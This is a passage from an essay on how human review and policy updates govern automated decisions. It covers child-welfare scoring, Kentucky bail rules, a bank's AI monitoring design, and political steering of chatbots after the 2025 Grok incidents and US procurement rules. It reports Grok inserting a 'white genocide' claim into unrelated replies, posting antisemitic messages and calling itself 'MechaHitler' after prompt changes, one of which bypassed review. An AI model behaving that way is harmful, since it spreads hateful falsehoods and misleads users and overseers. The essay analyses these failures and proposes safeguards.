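Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a report scored 11 to 15 if that score was too low. Among reports that the tool should have flagged, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations in the 11 to 15 range where the score had been too low, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range. It is not known what social workers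 would have found in the reports that staff closed.

Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. They did so noticeably only in the highest range, and even there they investigated more than half of the reports the tool had wrongly flagged. This may have been caution, since missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

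The hotline staff may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. They had relied partly on the call and on the county's records, which still showed the correct facts. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Someone who gives a score only some weight will offset some of its errors without detecting them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that they might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

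#### Why a fault is not a rule change

A faulty score and an outdated rule pose a similar problem, because in both cases the system gives wrong answers while people have information it lacks. But the hotline staff could rely on their usual practice, because the signs of danger to a child had not changed and staff had learned to recognise them before the tool existed. After a rule change, a reviewer's old habits are as out of date as the model. An official who has refused applicants above a certain income for ten years, for example, has to break a well-practised habit.

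The hotline staff in Allegheny County could look up the correct facts about a family in their records, whereas a benefits record doesn't show that Parliament has changed the income limit. But nobody had told the hotline staff about the fault, while governments usually publish new laws before they take effect. After a rule change, a reviewer who knows about the change could therefore do better than the hotline staff did, and one who doesn't could do much worse.

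### Kentucky's judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial or can leave on more lenient terms, without paying. In June 2011 a state law introduced a recommendation against money bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, but judges could still set it.

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, was the first to study the reform, in 2018. She used it to test what happens when a state requires judges to consider a risk score. Judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, but then drifted back towards their old habits.

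*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk score behind it. Judges already received information about each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011, when a reform added a recommendation but left the predictions unchanged. The reform therefore resembles updating a system without retraining its model, except that a judge had to agree before the new rule had any effect.

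Defendants with high scores got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group:

effect = change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants − change for high-risk defendants

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants alike, such as a general shift in judges' attitudes. The recommendation increased lenient bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, so 20% to 30% of these defendants would have received lenient bail anyway, and roughly 30% to 45% received it with the recommendation. On this estimate, judges still set money bail for more than half of the people for whom the law recommended against it.

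The recommendation gave judges no new information about risk, so it must have influenced them in some other way. Albright's explanation is that the public will blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but the judge can pass some of that blame to the legislature by pointing to the recommendation. This suggests that reviewers need protection from criticism as well as information if they are to carry out a new policy.

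Judges' discretion also meant that the new policy reached some defendants sooner than others. Judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

Judges elsewhere have used risk scores selectively too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited the scores in some hearings to justify punitive decisions. The judges faced heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties, and public scrutiny. People under these pressures may use a new system mostly to support decisions they would have made anyway.

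The adaptability claim assumes that reviewers want to follow the new rule. The evidence from Kentucky shows that they may prefer the old one, in which case their discretion delays the reform. Delay can sometimes be justified, because a judge may know about a threat to a witness that the score leaves out, which would be a good reason to override it. But facts about individual defendants cannot easily explain a general return to old habits unless the defendants also changed. Judges may also have grown more cautious after releases that went wrong, in which case the drift back was partly a considered response.

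### Release without a judge

Kentucky later took some of these decisions away from judges, which gives a rough idea of what happens without case-by-case review. Under its administrative release programme, eligible defendants with low or moderate risk scores can leave jail without a bond hearing. The programme was optional for each judge from November 2015 and mandatory statewide from January 2017, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*.

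Release remained optional for many low-level felonies, and the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research organisation, reports that this option went unused. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the state's Supreme Court temporarily ordered release for people charged with many of these offences, unless they were at high risk of committing new crimes.

Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimated that automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences cut the total time they spent in jail by 43%. The share who failed to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

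These figures are not directly comparable with those for the 2011 law because they cover less serious cases and measure time in jail instead of the type of bail. They do show that a fixed rule can change practice a great deal when no judge has to approve each case. The rule also led to more missed court dates, and it is unknown whether judges could have identified the people who went on to miss them.

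The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page describes a protocol that authorizes court staff to release defendants who meet specific criteria without contacting a judge. People are still involved, but the staff carry out the policy and have less freedom to substitute their own than a judge would. People who say that human involvement helps a system adapt rarely specify whether they mean carrying out a policy or being free to substitute another.

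### Designs that assume adaptability

Proposals for governing AI often include a process for updating policies and assume that it will make the system adaptable. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, the September 2026 design for finance by three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, would accept a policy update only with evidence and the owner's approval. The researchers want incidents, failed tests and feedback from regulators to lead to better policies, so that the system might even become "antifragile", meaning that stress improves it. Unusually for such a proposal, they say this is a research hypothesis that they have not demonstrated.

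The design comes with two simulations, and the rules stay the same in both. In the first, 200 credit-scoring components assess two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one with sparser credit records. Each component passes its own fairness check throughout, yet the gap in approval rates between the groups grows from 5 to 41 percentage points. When a monitor tracks all the components together and restricts some of them if the gap gets too wide, the gap stays at about 5 points.

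The second simulation tests a monitor that compares what the system does with what its owners expect it to do:

agreement = 1 − (difference between observed and expected decisions ÷ largest possible difference)

The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Agreement is 1 when the system makes each kind of decision exactly as often as expected, and falls towards 0 as the frequencies move away from those expected. In the simulation, the system's behaviour drifted in harmless ways before it took prohibited actions. The monitor typically gave a warning 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions.

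This monitor would probably miss a change in the law. A fixed model keeps behaving as it did before, so its decisions still match the expected pattern and the agreement score stays close to 1. The score falls only after a person notices the new law and updates the expected pattern to reflect it. The monitor can then show how much the system has to change.

The planned field tests come closer to testing the adaptability claim. One would compare organisations that leave their policies alone with those that amend them in response to problems and those that adapt them more actively. It would record whether later violations fall, how long approval takes and how often an update breaks something that used to work. Another would check after 6, 12 and 24 months whether human overseers perform better in organisations that require regular practice than in those that don't. Neither test would compare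 the same system with and without human review after a change in the law. The researchers acknowledge that a bank has an incentive to find that its own design works, and they want outside academics to have the right to publish the results, whatever they are.

### What reviewers need

The share of outdated decisions that reviewers correct is the product of several smaller shares:

share corrected = share of affected cases whose reviewer knows the new rule × share of those that she has time to check × share of those that she then changes

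If these shares are 90%, 60% and 80%, their product is 43%, so reviewers leave more than half of the outdated decisions uncorrected. Improving the lowest share usually helps most. For example, if an agency's reviewers already know the new rule but have no time to apply it, another training session will help little.

#### Knowing about the change

The students in the forecasting experiments were slow to detect a shift they hadn't been told about, so reviewers should be told what a new rule is, when it starts and which cases it covers. They also need enough skill to apply it. The Santander researchers argue that a credit analyst who hasn't exercised judgement for years can't meaningfully review an AI system's credit decisions. They propose testing reviewers' competence before automation begins, giving them realistic practice cases, and requiring them to requalify periodically. The practice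 cases would have to include the new rule, because practising on old cases would strengthen the wrong habits.

#### Checking the right cases

Reviewers can rarely check everything. Sending them only the cases the model is least certain about, which Andersen and Maalej call "active moderation", works as long as the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. After a rule change, the model can remain just as confident in its outdated answers, so those may never reach a reviewer.

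It would be better to select cases by the new rule, for example by sending reviewers every application from the group the rule affects. Review is most valuable when a program can find these cases but can't decide them. Under a new duty to treat vulnerable customers fairly, for instance, software might find recently bereaved customers, but a person still has to decide what is fair to each one.

#### Being able and willing to act

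Hotline staff in Allegheny County closed about a third of the flagged reports, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. That requirement may have discouraged them from disagreeing with the tool in less obvious cases. Kentucky's judges needed nobody's approval and still often declined to follow the new policy. Reviewers therefore need both the authority to depart from the system and a reason to use that authority in line with the new rule's purpose. If Albright's account of blame is right, an organisation could help by publicly promising to support staff who follow the new rule, even when a case turns out badly. It could also publish how often each office follows the rule, which would at least show whether staff were drifting back to old habits.

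#### Getting corrections into the system

An override changes only one decision. In Allegheny County, staff corrected for many wrong scores case by case, but the tool kept displaying wrong scores. Andersen and Maalej describe interfaces with a button for correcting a model's output, but the model will repeat its mistakes unless someone uses the corrections to update it.

Suppose a new rule affects 100 decisions a month and reviewers correct 43 of them. The other 57 remain wrong, which adds up to 684 wrong decisions in a year. If the corrections lead to an update after two months, the total is 114. The reviewers are equally good at their job in both cases, but far fewer people receive a wrong decision in the second because somebody used the overrides as a sign that the system was out of date. Andersen and Maalej warn that human input is expensive, which gives organisations another reason to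 record why a reviewer overrode a decision. Developers can learn much more from ten overrides with the note "new income limit" than from ten with no explanation.

Reviewers also need to be told about the update. Otherwise they may do what Jones and colleagues (2006) called "double counting" in forecasting, which is correcting a forecast for something the model already includes, such as a planned promotion. For example, an official who has spent two months reversing refusals just above an old income limit may keep reversing refusals after the update, and start approving people above the new limit.

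## What happens when an AI assistant is changed for political reasons?

Reviewers in banks, courts and benefits agencies correct decisions one at a time, but the developers of a chatbot can change its answers for everyone at once by editing its written instructions, or system prompt. It is less clear whether users do, or should, trust an assistant more because of this.

### Grok in May and July 2025

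Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it questions in public. Somebody changed the prompt for this account at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

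For a few hours that day, Grok repeatedly brought up the claim that white people in South Africa are victims of a genocide, whatever users had asked, including when a baseball podcast wanted a player's statistics. xAI reversed the change. On 16 May, it said that the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review of prompts.

xAI did not name the person or disclose exactly what had changed. Grok itself produced an account of the instruction, according to which it had to accept the genocide story as real and bring it up even in reply to unrelated questions. But chatbots often make things up, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* points out, so this is weak evidence of what the prompt contained.

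It was also the second such explanation in three months. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This time the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to stop employees from changing a prompt without review and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called the publication a first for a leading AI company, but Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024.

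Grok went wrong again less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok account, and the update brought back old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July, although xAI said it had noticed the problem that morning.

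xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and watching how the replies changed. Willison (2025), a programmer who reproduced xAI's statement on his blog, lists the three passages that the company blamed. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. These passages probably led Grok to imitate extremists who posted to it. xAI deleted the old code, apologised on 12 July and published the new prompt.

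Both incidents support half of the adaptability claim, because people changed what Grok said to everyone within hours, and changed it back, without retraining the model. But no law or public policy had changed in either case, so being able to change Grok quickly only helped xAI repair damage that this ability had made possible.

Instructions also proved to be an imprecise way to set a chatbot's politics. On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to steer Grok between "woke" and "mechahitler" answers with the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post, in which he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and hoped the next one would do better. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a few sentences can push a model to an extreme more easily than they can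 keep it at a chosen point.

Users had good reason to trust Grok less after this. They had learned that one person could bypass the review process, and then that an ordinary software update could do similar damage after xAI had promised better controls. This doesn't show that their trust actually fell. To show that, someone would have to ask the same people before and after.

### What the US government asks of vendors

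The US government openly set out to influence chatbots' politics through its own purchases. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's second failure. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them.

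*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

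The order left the details to the White House budget office, whose director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued them on 11 December. Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a "card" for the model, system or data, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and the test results;
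- guides that help users get good results;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

If the planned use calls for it, agencies can ask for more information, such as system prompts, content filters, training steps that affect factual accuracy, results on pairs of political questions, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. They had until 11 March 2026 to write the requirements into their purchasing procedures. An agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, and the order requires that vendor to pay for removing the system. Vought exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

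Neither document specifies whether a vendor should comply by editing instructions or by retraining. The order directs the budget office to avoid over-prescription and let vendors take different approaches, while the memo lists both training and system prompts as things an agency may examine. A vendor could therefore probably comply with a new system prompt, if the answers are acceptable. The order also allows vendors to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the prompt, specifications or test results.

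Neither document sets a maximum amount of slant or a standard test for it, so it is hard to tell whether a vendor has complied. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Brookings, a research institute, published a similar complaint that nobody can tell what freedom from such "dogmas" means in practice.

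#### Changes in 2026

The wording kept moving during 2026, mostly at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

| Date | Document | Rule on political slant |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | No slanting of answers towards ideological dogmas, and no hidden partisan judgements |
| June 2026 | GSA's draft contract clause | The same, with an explicit ban on adding bias through training data, further training, retrieved documents or system prompts |
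| September 2026 | GSA's final clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| October 2026 | Pentagon guidance | The order's two principles, in ready-made contract language |

The June draft would have settled the question about methods by banning biased prompts and biased training alike. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause, which took effect on 19 October, dropped that ban. The final clause seems much gentler on vendors, but it also lets the government run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The change gives vendors a vaguer duty and the government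 more discretion, which is an odd result for a policy against political interference. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work.

The older order and memo still apply. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon's guidance of 20 October describes compliance with both as mandatory, though the Pentagon's branches can adapt the contract language to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that a vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may have broken the principles. That is plenty of time to edit a system prompt but rarely enough to retrain and test a large model, so the deadline may favour quick edits of the kind that went wrong at xAI.

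### Do people trust a more neutral assistant?

The budget office's memo has "increasing public trust" in its title, which assumes that people trust a neutral model more. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected the best-known evidence on this in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Then 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers, without seeing the models' names, and made 180,126 judgements about their slant.

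Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant. People found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, and people, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future. Musk found this kind of instruction inadequate, but here it reduced perceived slant, perhaps because neutrality is easier to ask for than a particular kind of bluntness.

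This is decent evidence that instructions can make an assistant more acceptable to people who thought it was against them. It is only indirect evidence about trust, because participants stated their interest in using a model but never had to rely on its answers. They also judged how slanted the answers seemed, not whether they were true. Westwood and his colleagues point out that their questions mostly involved conflicts between values, which facts can't resolve. On a factual question, an answer that hedges to please both sides could seem more neutral but be less accurate.

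Perceived slant may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examined a Washington Post test that counted how often ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. The share was 62% without the test's 30-word limit on answers, and 34% without any of the test's instructions. A short answer may have room for only one side. An agency that tests a model with short answers could find a violation that its own staff would seldom see.

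*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a larger study from May 2026, proposes a definition of neutrality that might make such tests fairer. A model is neutral if people on opposing sides of an issue approve of its answers to a similar degree. If 80% of liberals and 50% of conservatives approve of one answer, and 65% of both groups approve of another, the second is more neutral. Balance alone isn't enough, since both groups could dislike an answer equally.

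*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports 208,152 evaluations by 7,434 people of 1,600 AI answers to prompts from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the models' default answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's. Approval was much lower when the user's question was politically charged than when a neutral question raised the same issue. The researchers conclude that developers could build models that keep the trust of people who disagree with each other. However, the study measured approval of single answers, and someone may like an answer without trusting the company that can change it.

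What people hear about a model can change how they respond to it, even if its answers stay the same. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans had a three-round conversation with a chatbot about something they wrongly believed. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that it was politically biased. According to a reader's online notes on the paper, the warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and general trust in chatbots by only 0.10.

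These people were trying to hold on to a mistaken belief, so the warning made them less willing to accept a correction. A public dispute about an assistant's politics might have the same effect on people who would have benefited from its answers. The small fall in general trust suggests that people can discount one political conversation without giving up on chatbots. But a single warning is much milder than months of news about a company that keeps changing its chatbot's views.

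### Who writes the rules, and who can see them?

System prompts are the most immediate way to control a model, but some companies also publish long documents that describe how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from businesses that build on the model, and those instructions above the user's. It also tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own. OpenAI revises the document every few months and keeps the dated versions online, so anyone can compare them.

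Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and, after seeking comments from outside experts, replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Under the new constitution, Claude should treat political questions even-handedly by default and refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

In both cases the company's own staff decide what goes in. The public can read the result and complain, but has no vote and no right of appeal. A new version of the document also has little effect on a model that is already trained, unless developers copy parts of it into the system prompt. The documents describe the companies' aims, so readers still have to test whether a model behaves as described. Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, told Fox News that developers must be "willing to share how you're steering the model". Westwood, Grimmer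 and Hall replied to OpenAI in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. They accepted that companies are trying to be neutral, but said that users weren't yet seeing it.

Both companies have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's set emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The researchers trained one small model on each set of rules. The two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test.

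In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and turned down or postponed others.

These projects show that a company can collect public views and turn them into rules. They did not test the trust claim's prediction that other people will trust an assistant more after learning that the public helped write its rules. Public input could raise or lower trust, because asking for input can lower trust if nobody uses it. Most of an assistant's users would not have taken part, so they would have to decide whether to believe that the public wrote the rules, just as they would with an agency's assurance that a human checks its decisions.

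### Responsiveness or stability?

The case for letting politics influence an assistant starts from the fact that somebody already chooses its politics. Hall observes in *AI's Political Architecture* that, without good ways to measure bias, technology executives choose the ideological direction of their models. Voters didn't elect those executives, so an elected government that objects to what it is buying has a better claim to set conditions. The US order applies only to federal purchases and expressly declines to regulate the private market in general. Leaving a model alone also doesn't make it neutral, because if most Americans see a left-wing slant, that slant remains. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that such a slant could divide society into people who trust AI systems and people who don't.

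The opposing worry is that whoever holds power will use the same tools to make assistants repeat their views. The Manhattan Institute itself notes that fairly cheap additional training can move a model to the left, the centre or the right. Hall sees a risk that the attempt to ban bias will become government censorship, because the administration has not defined bias or explained how to measure it. The order also names only one dogma, DEI, which the president's opponents favour. Vought's memo leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it restates the principle, but the order still contains them.

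The government's buying power can also affect more users than the order intends, because a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions may sell the government's version to everyone. The party in power can also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A future Democratic president could keep the contract terms and change the list of dogmas.

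Separating two kinds of political change resolves part of this disagreement. When Congress changes a tax threshold, an assistant should give the new figure. When a new government takes office with different views on race or immigration, the historical record stays the same. An assistant should be able to report the new policy and the arguments for it immediately, without adopting them. Some cases in between are hard, such as an official redefinition of a disputed term, but neither Grok incident was one of them. In one, Grok brought up South Africa when a user asked about baseball.

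#### Safeguards

Publishing the instructions is the most popular remedy, and its record at xAI is mixed. It lets outsiders spot a strange line and compare versions. But xAI began publishing prompts in May and still had the July failure, because a code update brought in old instructions. A published prompt is only useful if it is the text the model receives. Outsiders also can't use it to detect slant that comes from training, which is where Musk said the problem was.

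Telling people when an assistant they rely on has changed would help them decide when to check it again. GSA's clause requires vendors to tell the government about material changes, but it gives ordinary users no such right, even though their trust is at stake. Few people would read a list of every edited sentence, so it would be more practical for developers to publish a short notice whenever they change how an assistant handles a political subject, with the old and new wording side by side.

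Outside review is the more promising way to catch changes that users wouldn't notice. The two large rating studies show how it could work. Before a release, a panel with members from both parties would compare the old and new answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. If approval dropped sharply among members of one party, the developer would have to explain why. Such panels can measure a shift in perceived slant, but companies might not act on the result. A panel also can't tell whether the popular answer is true, so reviewers would need to check factual questions separately.

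Simpler tests would have been enough for Grok. The May instruction affected replies about baseball, so running the new prompt on a hundred ordinary questions would probably have revealed the fault in minutes. Tests of the July instructions might have needed to include some hostile posts, since the instructions were to match the tone of whatever Grok was answering.

All this takes time, which matters if the assistant is already doing harm. Developers can avoid most of the conflict by treating rollbacks differently from new instructions. They could restore the last tested version immediately, without anyone's approval, as xAI needed to do on the morning of 8 July. A new instruction on a political subject would still need a second person's approval, a test and a public notice. An urgent instruction reflecting a change in the law could go through faster if it came with a link to the law, which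 any user could check.
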